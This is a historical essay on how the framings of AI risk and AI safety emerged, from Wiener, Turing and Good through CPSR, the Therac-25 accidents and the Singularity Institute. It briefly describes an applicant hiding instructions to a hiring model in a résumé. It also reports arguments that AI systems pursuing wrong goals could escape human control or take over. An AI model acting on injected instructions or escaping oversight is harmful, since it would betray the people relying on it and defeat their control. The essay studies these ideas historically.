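# How the concepts of AI risk and AI safety were formed

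## What the terms mean and how a framing can be traced

AI safety is a field of research and policy that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. People in the field disagree about which harms it covers. Some count any harm, from a car that misreads a road sign to a chatbot that worsens a user's depression. Others reserve the name for catastrophes, especially existential risk, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Other groups describe the problems with AI differently. Fairness researchers study how automated systems treat groups of people unequally, security specialists study attackers and misuse, and trade unions and labor economists study the effects on work. Supporters of each description compete for attention, money and a place in law, often over the same events.

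Suppose a company uses a model to sort job applications, and the model rejects many qualified people. A fairness researcher would compare rejection rates between women and men, or between racial groups, and would suspect the training data, since a model that learns from past hiring decisions can learn past prejudices. The researcher would see the harm as done to a group, and would propose an audit, a corrected model and a way for rejected applicants to contest the result. A security specialist would look for an attacker, such as an applicant who hides instructions to the model in a résumé, which may push it to the top and better ones down. Filtering the incoming files would stop this trick, but it would not help a woman whom the model marks down without anyone's interference.

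For a trade union, the problem begins with the employer's decision to let a machine do the hiring. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) suggests stronger employment laws to protect workers as automation grows, a demand that would still apply if the hiring model were perfectly fair. A safety engineer would treat a wrongful rejection as a malfunction and ask how often it happens, how much damage it does and which human check could catch it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, took roughly this view in 2023. According to *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025), the institute listed discriminatory hiring algorithms alongside self-driving car crashes among the accidental harms that AI safety should cover. An engineer with a more traditional view might not consider wrongful rejection a safety problem, because nobody is injured and nothing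 breaks.

Each of these descriptions is a framing, which means it defines what counts as the harm, who suffers it, what causes it and how to remedy it. All four descriptions can be true of the same hiring model. But legislators and managers tend to build a law or a team around only one, leaving the problems the other three would have addressed for someone else to fix.

### Risk, safety, alignment and existential risk

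Engineers describe risk by two quantities, how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey that over 100 experts helped to prepare, call risk the combination of the two. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, multiplies them:

risk = likelihood × severity

Because risk multiplies likelihood by severity, a very remote catastrophe can outweigh a likely accident. A tool with a 10 percent chance of killing 100 people in a year carries an expected loss of 10 lives, while a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive carries an expected loss of 8,000. This comparison is useful only if there is a sound basis for the one-in-a-million figure. Engineers can estimate the likelihood of an accident from similar past cases, but for an event without precedent they have to argue for a figure.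 If that figure is wrong by a factor of 100, the expected loss is too. Habli warns that risk is partly a social construct, and wants the people exposed to it to have a say in what is acceptable.

That last word comes from system safety, the engineering discipline that deals with the dangers of aircraft, cars and nuclear plants. Under the discipline's dominant definition, as Fearnley and Habli set it out, a system is safe when it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health covers death, bodily injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma. Industrial standards such as IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems and ISO 26262 for road vehicles build on this definition. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lays out the fixed order of the work. Engineers identify hazards (say, a car's camera misreading a "slow down" sign in fog), assess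 and control the risk, set an acceptable level, and document an argument that the system meets it. On this view, a system is safe or unsafe for a particular use, so the same image classifier may be safe for sorting holiday photographs and unsafe in a hospital.

This baseline is useful because it is stable and written down, but it isn't neutral. It treats damage to a car as harm, but not the loss of a job. Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What?*, describe growing pressure from governments and researchers to widen it for AI. Its scope has also changed over time. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) borrows its title from Ralph Nader's 1960s attack on the American car industry (AUC is a measure of a model's accuracy). Nader's broader notion of car safety included the "second collision", in which the occupants strike the inside of the vehicle. The paper argues by analogy that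 AI safety should concern the harms that marginalized communities suffer now, in the social systems where the models operate.

Habli separates safety from security by intent, treating unintended harm as a safety accident and malicious harm as a security event. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) likewise limits safety to unintended harm, in settings without an adversary. Bengio and colleagues' glossary instead defines a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm through malfunction or malicious misuse, and a secure system as one that withstands technical interference such as a cyberattack. If a chatbot helped a terrorist with a weapon, that would be a security event under Habli's definition but a safety failure under Bengio and colleagues'.

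Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers, its users or humanity intend or value. The term is difficult mostly because it covers these different aims. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment by intended behavior, goals and values together, and cautions that other authors use definitions that are not equivalent. David Krueger, a researcher who has long worked on existential risk, separates two of the meanings in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*. A system has intent alignment if it behaves as intended, and value alignment if it acts in accordance with someone's values.

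Neither is the same as safety. A hiring model that ranks applicants exactly as a prejudiced employer wishes is well aligned with the employer but still harms applicants. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues more generally that safety engineers look for harm that a system does even when it meets its specification, and that developers who equate safety with meeting their own intent give themselves a reason not to look for it.

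An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is lower. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* quotes one definition that sets it at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, so a cyberattack that killed 5,000 people would be catastrophic but not existential. Writers often conflate the two. Wang, for instance, describes California's 2024 bill SB 1047 as aimed at existential risks, although by his own account it covered mass casualties and large financial damage short of extinction.

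### Concept creep, boundary objects and epistemic communities

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for how words for harm come to cover more over time. Creep is vertical when a word extends to milder cases and horizontal when it extends to cases of another kind. In the 1970s psychologists used "bullying" for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone weaker. They later applied it to single or unintended acts, which is vertical creep, and to adults' conduct at work and online, which is horizontal creep.

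Fearnley and Habli find both horizontal and vertical creep in AI safety when they compare it with the system-safety baseline. Horizontal creep has added systemic injustice, such as biased hiring, and existential risk. Vertical creep has added the anxiety or low mood that chatbots and social media feeds can cause. They call this neither progress nor decline. Wider definitions push developers to specify which harms they mean, but the field can become so broad that the word "safety" no longer guides anyone. After the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that safety had been stretched to include "Pretty much all values under the sun".

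Whether AI safety appears to have broadened or narrowed depends on where a writer starts. Fearnley and Habli start from engineering and see expansion. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, also start from engineering, citing decades of work on robust and reliable systems, but see recent discussion narrowing to existential risk. Krueger starts from the people who feared extinction. In *Alignment and safety part one*, he writes that they adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern respectable by linking it to ordinary problems such as car crashes, and that some later promoted "AI existential safety" to counter the resulting dilution. Each account fits some of the texts.

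Concept creep describes one tendency, but words for harm can also narrow in meaning. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, environmental damage and copyright. Bengio and colleagues left these out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, though they kept a chapter on labor markets.

Wang instead uses the idea of a boundary object, something that lets several communities work together on a loose shared understanding without agreeing on a precise definition. His clearest case is Executive Order 14110, which the White House issued in 2023 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. The order dealt with civil rights, job disruption, biological security and foreign actors' training of AI models, so advocates with little else in common could each find their own concern in it. The disagreement returns when somebody has to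 decide what counts as safe. Wang compares SB 1047 with the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which included discrimination under safety, and observes that a model could pass as safe under either and fail under the other.

A boundary object lasts because nobody insists on settling what it means. Galanos, in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, borrows the concept of closure from the sociology of technology to describe the opposite outcome, in which competing groups stop disputing what a technology is and one account prevails.

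An epistemic community is a network of specialists who share commitments, methods and standards of evidence, and whose advice influences policymakers. Following a study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) applies the term to AI safety because its researchers share a concern with long-term and catastrophic risk and their funding networks overlap. The concept shifts attention from the words researchers use to who trains and funds them. It can also make a group look more uniform than it is. For example, Krueger recalls that when he joined the British government's AI safety institute as a founding research director, the other research director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher.

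### The dispute over what AI safety covers

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition of AI safety research. Under their "Safety Conception", a project counts if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from building or using AI systems. Work on bias, misinformation and breaches of privacy therefore qualifies just as work on bioterrorism does. The definition excludes work on whether an institution holds its power legitimately, or on justice for people whom a system has already harmed, because such work is mainly about something other than reducing harm.

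The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would accept this definition, but that the field often uses another. They cite a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues that describes "The AI Safety Problem" as the threat that advanced systems may wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it. The philosophers call this the Catastrophic Conception and hold that it is as old as the phrase "AI safety". They also reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, because that would exclude philosophical work on whether an intelligent machine would have reasons to seek power.

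Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject the catastrophic definition partly because large and small harms can have the same explanation. Most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods don't change with the size of the harm. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text it learned from. They also argue that a field that ranks projects by how much harm they can be expected to prevent should prevent more of it than a field that excludes every harm below some threshold. They answer the worry that work on catastrophes would then lose out by saying that it would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect that it wouldn't.

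Silva and Oduro report that Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, defended putting catastrophe first by telling an interviewer in 2023 that once everyone is extinct the other issues cease to matter. Bengio and colleagues give practical reasons for their narrow scope. They argue that emerging risks are highly uncertain, which makes careful analysis especially valuable, and that other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, can assess the broader concerns. The journalist Reed Albergotti, whom Fearnley and Habli quote, defends a narrow scope by comparison with the American agency that protects workers from physical harm, which he says nobody asks to prevent discrimination or save jobs as well.

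The argument from consequences is weaker than it looks, because ranking work by expected harm prevented requires roughly correct estimates, and estimates are least reliable for unprecedented events. A field that funds what it can measure may underfund work on dangers it can't measure, while one that protects a subject may keep funding it long after it stops deserving the money. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also assume that concerns excluded from AI safety get neglected, whereas Bengio and colleagues rely on others to take them up. Which of them is right depends on what happened to those concerns.

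### What documents can prove, and three possible outcomes

An open letter shows who signed a statement and when, but the signers may have had different reasons, and a short text often attracts signatures because it leaves the reasons out. Court exhibits are better evidence of what people wanted, since they can include emails that the writers did not expect to become public. But lawyers choose exhibits to win a case, the rest of a correspondence may stay sealed, and a founder writing to a possible donor has reason to be less than fully honest even in private.

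Funding records provide firmer evidence. A grant database lists each grant's funder, recipient, amount and stated purpose. It usually omits rejected applications and what companies spend on their own staff. The funder also chooses the label, so a grant for "AI safety" may pay for work on bias. The public tax returns of American nonprofits list total income, spending and executives' pay, which can be checked against an organization's announcements. They rarely divide spending by type of risk, and charities can generally keep their donors' names private. The wording of laws and official declarations shows which harms are officially recognized and what duties follow, but other evidence is needed to show how the rules are enforced and how a clause was negotiated.

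Counts of research papers depend on definitions just as much as any of these, though they look more objective. Silva and Oduro sorted conference papers into safety and ethics using a deliberately narrow definition of safety, the one AI companies use in their own risk policies. Their ethics labels closely matched those from an earlier study of overlapping conferences, but their safety labels did not, because the earlier study had counted robustness and explainability as safety. They concede that their finding that race research falls under ethics follows partly from how they defined the categories. They therefore also recorded each abstract's vocabulary and where each paper was published, which don't depend on the label.

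A rising framing displaces a rival when it takes attention, money or official standing that the rival had or would otherwise have had. A fall in the rival's share is not enough to show this. If a funder's budget grows from $100 million to $300 million while its fairness grants grow from $40 million to $60 million, the share going to fairness falls from 40 to 20 percent, even though fairness researchers receive 50 percent more money. Good evidence would be an actual loss that can be linked to the rising framing, such as a memo that moves posts from one team to the other, or a revised law that replaces discrimination with catastrophe. Showing what the rival would otherwise have had is harder because it requires a comparison, for example with a similar country or funder where the rising framing never caught on. If the rival fared no better there, the case for displacement is much weaker.

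Absorption means that one framing takes over a rival's concern under its own name, often in changed form. The discussion paper for the 2023 summit appears to do this when it lists bias and labor disruption among the harms by which to judge whether AI is safe. To establish absorption, one has to find the same harm in both framings and then check whether the remedy came with it. For example, a company's safety team might score its models on hiring bias while rejected applicants still have no way to appeal. The team would then have absorbed the harm but not the part of the fairness remedy that gave applicants some power.

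In separate coexistence, each framing keeps its own funders, conferences and laws, and grows or shrinks for its own reasons. Evidence for it would include stable budgets from different sources and few shared authors, a pattern related to the research silos that *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyzes. A single decision that trades one concern for the other would be evidence against it. When the *International AI Safety Report* was narrowed in 2026, bias lost its place in the report and, with it, official standing. Whether this is coexistence or displacement depends on facts outside the report. If the United Nations panel takes up bias with comparable authority, the outcome is closer to coexistence; if no comparable body does, it is displacement. A concern can also be absorbed in a company's policy while remaining separate in employment law.

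## Norbert Wiener and other early warnings about automated machines, 1949–1990s

Long before anyone spoke of AI safety, Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), warned that automatic machines would destroy jobs and that people could lose control of the machines. During the Second World War he worked on a radar-guided system for aiming anti-aircraft guns, and in 1948 he founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, in which a device measures the result of its action and uses it to correct the next one. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature and switches the heater off when the room is warm enough.

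### The letter to Walter Reuther

In 1949 a leading industrial corporation asked Wiener whether it should start making servomechanisms, devices that control motion by feedback. His technical recommendation would be a small, cheap, fast computer that took in readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers as numbers and whose output turned shafts on the factory floor. Sensors would monitor the shafts and send readings back to the computer. Skilled people would have to program each installation, but manufacturers could mass-produce the hardware.

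Wiener turned the corporation down, and on 13 August he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, to explain why. In the letter, which circulates online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), he predicted a "factory without employees" and gave the automobile assembly line as his example. He guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, but that mass unemployment might follow within two years if a war made it urgent to replace workers who had joined the armed forces.

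Wiener offered to support the union, without pay, in either of two policies. It could get ahead of the corporations by taking part in producing the machines and securing the profits for an organization that served labor, or it could try to suppress the idea altogether. If Reuther wasn't interested, Wiener would have to look for an honest industrial firm, and he knew of none that was both honest enough and strong enough to keep control of the invention. He thought that refusing to take part himself would achieve little, because other engineers would soon have the same idea.

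In this letter, Wiener warned of harm from machines that work perfectly. He blamed the "present industrial set-up", and one of his remedies was to change who owned the machines, which engineers could not do by improving the design.

Wiener's earlier approaches to unions had disappointed him. In a passage of *Cybernetics*, reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948), he recalled a sympathetic hearing from one or two senior people in the CIO, then one of the two large American union federations. They agreed with him that most union officials understood shop-floor disputes and wages but were unprepared for questions about the survival of labor itself. Adamson adds in *The socialism of Norbert Wiener* that a leader of the typographers' union ignored Wiener's warning that machines would take over the trade within a generation, which they did.

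Reuther telegraphed within days that he was deeply interested and wanted to meet once the union had finished negotiating with Ford. The Walter P. Reuther Library in Detroit keeps copies of their correspondence. In a 1956 memoir, Wiener praised Reuther's circle for a breadth of view he had found lacking in other union officials. But the union never took up Wiener's proposal to own the machines.

### Jobs and control in the same texts

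Wiener discussed unemployment and loss of control together. The novelist Samuel Butler had imagined machines dominating people in the nineteenth century, and Wiener wrote in *Cybernetics* that the new machines made this an immediate and literal problem. In the next sentence he called them mechanical slaves. He then argued that anyone who competes with slave labor has to accept the conditions of slave labor. The steam shovel had already made it impossible to live by digging, because no wage a laborer could survive on was low enough to compete. He expected computers to do the same to routine mental work, eventually leaving people of average ability or less with nothing to sell that anyone would pay for.

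He repeated the argument in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), which Language Log's *AI panics* quotes at length. He predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke", and said that white-collar workers were as exposed as manual ones. He also wrote that the new industrial revolution could destroy humanity.

The *New York Times* commissioned Norbert Wiener to describe the coming machine age, asked for rewrites and never printed the result, according to io9's *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted The Computerized World We Live In*. Almost nobody read the essay until the paper published a long excerpt in 2013. MIT's archive holds a typescript of it, *The Machine Age* (1949), labelled version 3. In it Wiener foresaw "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if employers kept valuing people as factories did then. He also wrote that machines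 would do what people asked of them, which might differ from what people ought to ask. He warned that every bit of independence engineers gave to machines that learn could become defiance.

Wiener's views on control changed over time. Adamson quotes the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, in which Wiener dismissed the danger that machines might take control of humanity on their own, because the machines were far too crude. He feared instead that a person or group would use them to control everyone else. By the end of the decade, he was much less confident that machines would stay crude.

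In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener suggested that the same motive could lead a manager to replace workers with machines and an official to let a computer decide when to launch missiles. He described the "gadget worshiper", a manager or engineer who is impatient with people because they are unreliable and answer back. Machines appeal to such people as subordinates that need no consideration. They also let such people avoid blame for a disastrous decision by saying that an objective device made it. In a single sentence, Wiener condemned the use of automation for personal profit and for nuclear war as one sin.

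### The 1960 argument and Arthur Samuel's reply

Wiener gave his most careful account of losing control in "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", which *Science* published in May 1960. He began with machines that learn. Such a machine, he later explained in the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?* (1964), examines the results of its policy and adjusts certain quantities in it to do better. His standard example was a checkers program that came to beat its inventor regularly, until the inventor learned more about the game. The designer of such a machine can't foresee all its moves.

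Wiener's second point was about speed. People might eventually be able to understand any machine, but that doesn't help if the machine acts before they understand it, just as seeing a wall doesn't help a driver who sees it too late to stop.

He then turned to the purpose that people give the machine. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for money and receive it as compensation for their son's death. A computer could grant wishes in the same way. If officers train one on war games that are won on points, it may find a strategy that wins on points but sacrifices the country. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they can't effectively interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

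The conclusion depends on all three premises together. People can correct a badly chosen purpose if the machine is slow enough to stop, and they can check a fast machine in advance if its behavior is fixed. They can do neither if a machine with the wrong goal learns and acts quickly. The argument holds even if the machine lacks consciousness, malice and superhuman general intelligence. Wiener still used the language of labor here, observing that slave owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together.

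Arthur Samuel of IBM, the inventor of the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. According to the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that, apart from rare malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that someone has not put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by the programmer's rules.

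Samuel was right that people remain responsible for what they build, and Wiener agreed. When asked in 1964 whether machines could start a war and doom mankind, Wiener said they could only if people created a setup that let them. But Samuel's point about subsidiary intentions does not answer Wiener's main worry. Samuel gave his program a scoring method and a learning procedure, and the program used them to find moves he had not thought of. That is harmless in checkers, where winning is the aim, but in the war game the same process produces a strategy that nobody wants, even though every step follows from instructions that somebody gave.

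Samuel did not change his mind. His *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. He also noted that Wiener had underestimated computers in the early 1950s and had been complacent then partly because of that mistake. He added that the automatic factory was still not fully a reality.

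### Turing's remark and Good's intelligence explosion

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, reached a related conclusion by different reasoning. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion program in Manchester, he argued that machines that could think would soon surpass people, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and he offered no remedy. Like Wiener, he cited Butler. He also touched lightly on jobs, saying that intellectuals would oppose such machines for fear of losing their work, but that they would be mistaken because they would have plenty to do in trying to keep up.

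I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, turned the idea into an explicit argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

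The weak step in Good's argument is the assumption that the improvement repeats. Even if a machine can design one better successor, each further improvement may not be as large or as easy as the last, and Good did not prove that it would be. His paper was more hopeful than its later reputation suggests, and opens with the claim that humanity's survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In notes from the late 1990s, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction".

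Wiener wrote that workers would be the first victims, whereas Good saw a risk to mankind as a whole and proposed that the machine be docile. A union could do little with Good's argument, and it would be hard to say what an employer should do differently before the machine existed.

### The automation debate of the 1960s

The warning about jobs, by contrast, reached businesses and government quickly. In the early 1950s, Time reported that a management society in New York had listened respectfully to Wiener at a dinner. Another speaker, the public administration expert Luther Gulick, estimated that machines could replace 78.4 percent of the men in factories with more than 100 employees and 16.5 percent of white-collar staff. He expected about 7.5 million workers to lose their jobs in ten years. A vice president of Remington Rand, which made the UNIVAC computer, replied that society had always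 accepted new tools gradually.

Reuther took the issue to Congress in 1955. According to Time's *Automation*, he described an engine-block line on which 41 workers did what had once taken 117, and asked the government to plan for more such cuts. Some of his own members wanted more than planning. In *Workers Battle Automation* (1960), Charles Denby, a Detroit auto worker and editor, criticized Reuther for telling workers not to fight progress. The pamphlet's headings refer to speed-up, exhaust fumes and "Death by Automation". These workers saw automation as a physical danger as well as a threat to their pay, so their complaint was close to one a safety engineer would recognize.

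By 1963 most union leaders wanted a 35-hour week. The Harvard Crimson (1963) quotes Reuther calling this a "negative defense mechanism" that labor had to use because society was not dealing with unemployment. The secretary of labor proposed better education instead.

On 22 March 1964, four days after Wiener's death, a group including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution", about revolutions in automation, weapons and human rights. The signers argued that computers joined to self-regulating machines would need less and less human labor, so a system that paid people only for work would break down. They wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income as a right. They also pointed out that Black Americans were demanding an equal chance at jobs just as those jobs were disappearing. The memorandum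 connected automation with racial inequality decades before researchers began to audit algorithms for bias.

Johnson appointed a commission on automation the same year. Its 14 members included Reuther and the head of IBM, Thomas Watson Jr. In its 1966 report, the commission concluded that machines eliminate particular jobs but that total unemployment depends mainly on total spending in the economy. According to an article on the history site Bunk, the members still recommended a basic income for all families, free public education through grade 14 and guaranteed full employment, but the government shelved the proposals as the economy and the political mood changed. Unemployment had fallen from around 7 percent in 1961 to about 4 percent when the report appeared.

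The view of automation as a labor problem lost its official standing in the United States in the late 1960s. Falling unemployment explains this better than competition from another account of the dangers of computers, since hardly anyone was campaigning then about machines that might take control.

### Computers, nuclear war and a radiation machine

Two later groups of computer specialists took up the control problem but were not concerned with superhuman machines. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) began in 1981 as discussions among researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory and became a formal organization in 1983. Its members feared that the armed forces would trust software with decisions about nuclear war. They opposed the Pentagon's military AI research program and President Reagan's missile defense plan.

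Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist active in CPSR, explained the technical reason in a 1985 essay, "The Limits of Correctness". He described a night in 1960 when an American early-warning radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon and the system reported a massive Soviet attack, because its designers had not accounted for the moon. Programmers can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification, Smith argued, but the specification rests on a simplified model of the world, and no proof shows that the model includes everything that matters. This is close to Wiener's warning about wrong purposes, although Smith's point was that a program with a sound purpose can still fail if its model of the world is incomplete.

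CPSR's members argued against building a missile shield because its first realistic test would be an actual nuclear war. They treated this as a political question and did not propose a research program to make the shield safe. CPSR named its annual award after Wiener and gave the first, in 1987, to David Parnas, a software engineer who had resigned from a Pentagon advisory panel over the shield. The 1990 award went to Kristen Nygaard, a Norwegian computer scientist who had helped metalworkers' unions gain a say in how employers introduced computers. CPSR, at least, still treated Wiener's two concerns as connected.

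The other group studied accidents. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a Canadian radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses and killed at least three of them. The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times stronger, with a metal target in its path to convert the beam to X-rays and weaken it. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. She finished within the roughly eight seconds the machine took to set its magnets, and the software registered only part of the change. The strong beam came on without the target, and the screen showed only "Malfunction 54". The patient was due to receive 180 rads and received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000.

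Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, and Clark Turner published an investigation of the Therac-25 accidents in 1993. They found the same programming error in an older model, the Therac-20, where it had hurt nobody because independent hardware switches cut off the beam. The manufacturer had left these switches out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. It estimated the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion but gave no justification for the figure. When hospitals reported injuries, the company at first insisted that an overdose was impossible.

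Leveson and Turner therefore did not treat any single bug as the cause of the accidents. Fixing one error would leave others, and a different error injured a patient in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. They recommended hardware protection that doesn't depend on the software, simpler programs, realistic risk analysis and a duty to investigate and report incidents. The accidents also expose a gap in Samuel's reply to Wiener, because the computer harmed patients while carrying out a program that a person had written.

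### What later histories kept

Later writers have mostly used the parts of these texts that suit their own field. Nick Bostrom quotes Good's intelligence explosion in the first chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), and the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses Wiener's 1960 sentence about purposes, together with Turing's remark, in *Human Compatible* (2019). Information Age quotes Turing beside a warning that networked machines could escape human control. When Wiener's lost essay appeared in 2013, io9 chose the passage on the falling value of factory workers, and Vice the one on machines that learn. The philosopher Bynum treats Wiener as the founder of information ethics, a lineage that need not involve existential risk.

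*Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* is a 2013 post written for a project of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the risk from superhuman AI. It says that Wiener's fables about machines that grant wishes too literally parallel the institute's own concerns, but calls his forecast about jobs naive. It cites American unemployment, which hovered around 6 percent when Wiener wrote and around 7 percent in later decades, and the standard economic view that displaced workers find other work. In the discussion below the post, the writer concludes that the case of Wiener and automation has little relevance to the project.

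The post gives reasons for rejecting the labor warning. They are sound against Wiener's timetable, which was far too short, but weaker against his conditional claim. As one commenter objected, Wiener was describing what would happen once machines could do whatever an average person can do, and no such machines had yet existed. The same allowance has to apply to the warnings about labor and about control, since nobody in 2013 had lost control of a superhuman machine either. Wiener's biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman reach the opposite judgment in Technology and Society's *Reintroducing Wiener*, arguing that employment was starting to move in the direction he had predicted.

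Most readers learned about CPSR and the Therac-25 in courses on software engineering and computer ethics, but Leveson's work eventually entered the AI safety literature. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, included her later model of accidents in a 2024 textbook, in a chapter on safety engineering.

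## The Singularity Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and existential risk, 2000–2014

In the 1990s, while software engineers were studying accidents such as those of the Therac-25, transhumanists were looking forward to superhuman machines. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the biological limits on human intelligence, health and lifespan. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) trace their community to the late 1980s and 1990s, when the internet brought scattered enthusiasts together. Many of them wrote to the Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991 and covered nanotechnology, freezing the dead and artificial minds. Its contributors included Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American teenager.

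Much of the transhumanists' talk about AI went back to a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. He popularized the word "singularity" for the point at which machines surpass people and the future becomes impossible to predict. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) recounts that Vinge took up Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and listed possible consequences, including the "physical extinction of the human race". He also expected machines to take over increasingly high-level work before the singularity, and he saw mass unemployment, which Wiener had wanted unions to address, as a sign that it was near.

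Few scientists took this seriously. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil on or beyond "the visionary fringe", though he gave civilization only even odds of surviving the century.

### The plan to build a Friendly AI

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, they described its purpose on its tax returns as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The following April, Yudkowsky (2001) announced that the institute had become a tax-exempt charity and that its long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity". The institute would design and teach a "seed AI", a program that could understand and rewrite itself.

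The institute worried about the danger of AI, but saw it as a problem for the builders to solve. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), published by KurzweilAI, defines a Friendly AI as one whose actions are on the whole beneficial to humans and humanity. Yudkowsky (2001) set out a design for one in the book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He did not want programmers to write a fixed list of rules, because they would get some of them wrong. The machine's main goal would be friendliness itself, and it would treat what its programmers told it as evidence about what friendliness is. It would then have a reason to accept corrections, which would help it reach that goal.

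Alex_Altair's *Creating Friendly AI* also summarizes an argument for hurry, which is that Friendly AI requires deep understanding, while a team that understands little might still produce an unfriendly AI if it has enough computing power. Faster computers therefore help such a team more than one working carefully on Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable" (quoted in Hibbard 2003, *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*). Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, considered this a fundamental error because he thought safe AI depended on politics. Both men feared a badly designed superhuman machine, but Yudkowsky relied on the skill of whoever built it first, which left the public no part in the decision.

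In 2004 Yudkowsky asked whose values the machine should serve. He proposed that it should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", wherever people's wishes would then agree, and he called this "coherent extrapolated volition". Burden points out that Yudkowsky left open how much agreement would be enough.

### When the aim changed

The institute later gave up trying to build such a machine and concentrated on preventing harm from one. Burden finds it unclear exactly when this happened, and the surviving documents show a gradual change. Yudkowsky has called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete. The purpose stated on the institute's tax returns did not change until 2007. *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes the mission as lowering the risks of creating AI.

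The Singularity Institute still hoped to build Friendly AI. In February 2011, according to notes published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2011), Yudkowsky was going to a conference at Google to make contacts for a Friendly AI team "down the line". The institute's strategic plan from that year includes solving open problems in Friendly AI theory and estimating current levels of risk. In early 2013 the organization became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and, by Open Philanthropy's account, turned mainly to technical research. MIRI's 2018 tax return, which the nonprofit database Siviq reproduces, still gives as one of the organization's purposes, as necessary, to "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals".

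The institute's official purpose changed in 2007, and by 2010 it publicly presented itself as working on prevention, but building a superintelligence remained a fallback for years. The two aims were compatible because, if somebody was going to build a superintelligence anyway, the best protection might be for careful people to build a friendly one first.

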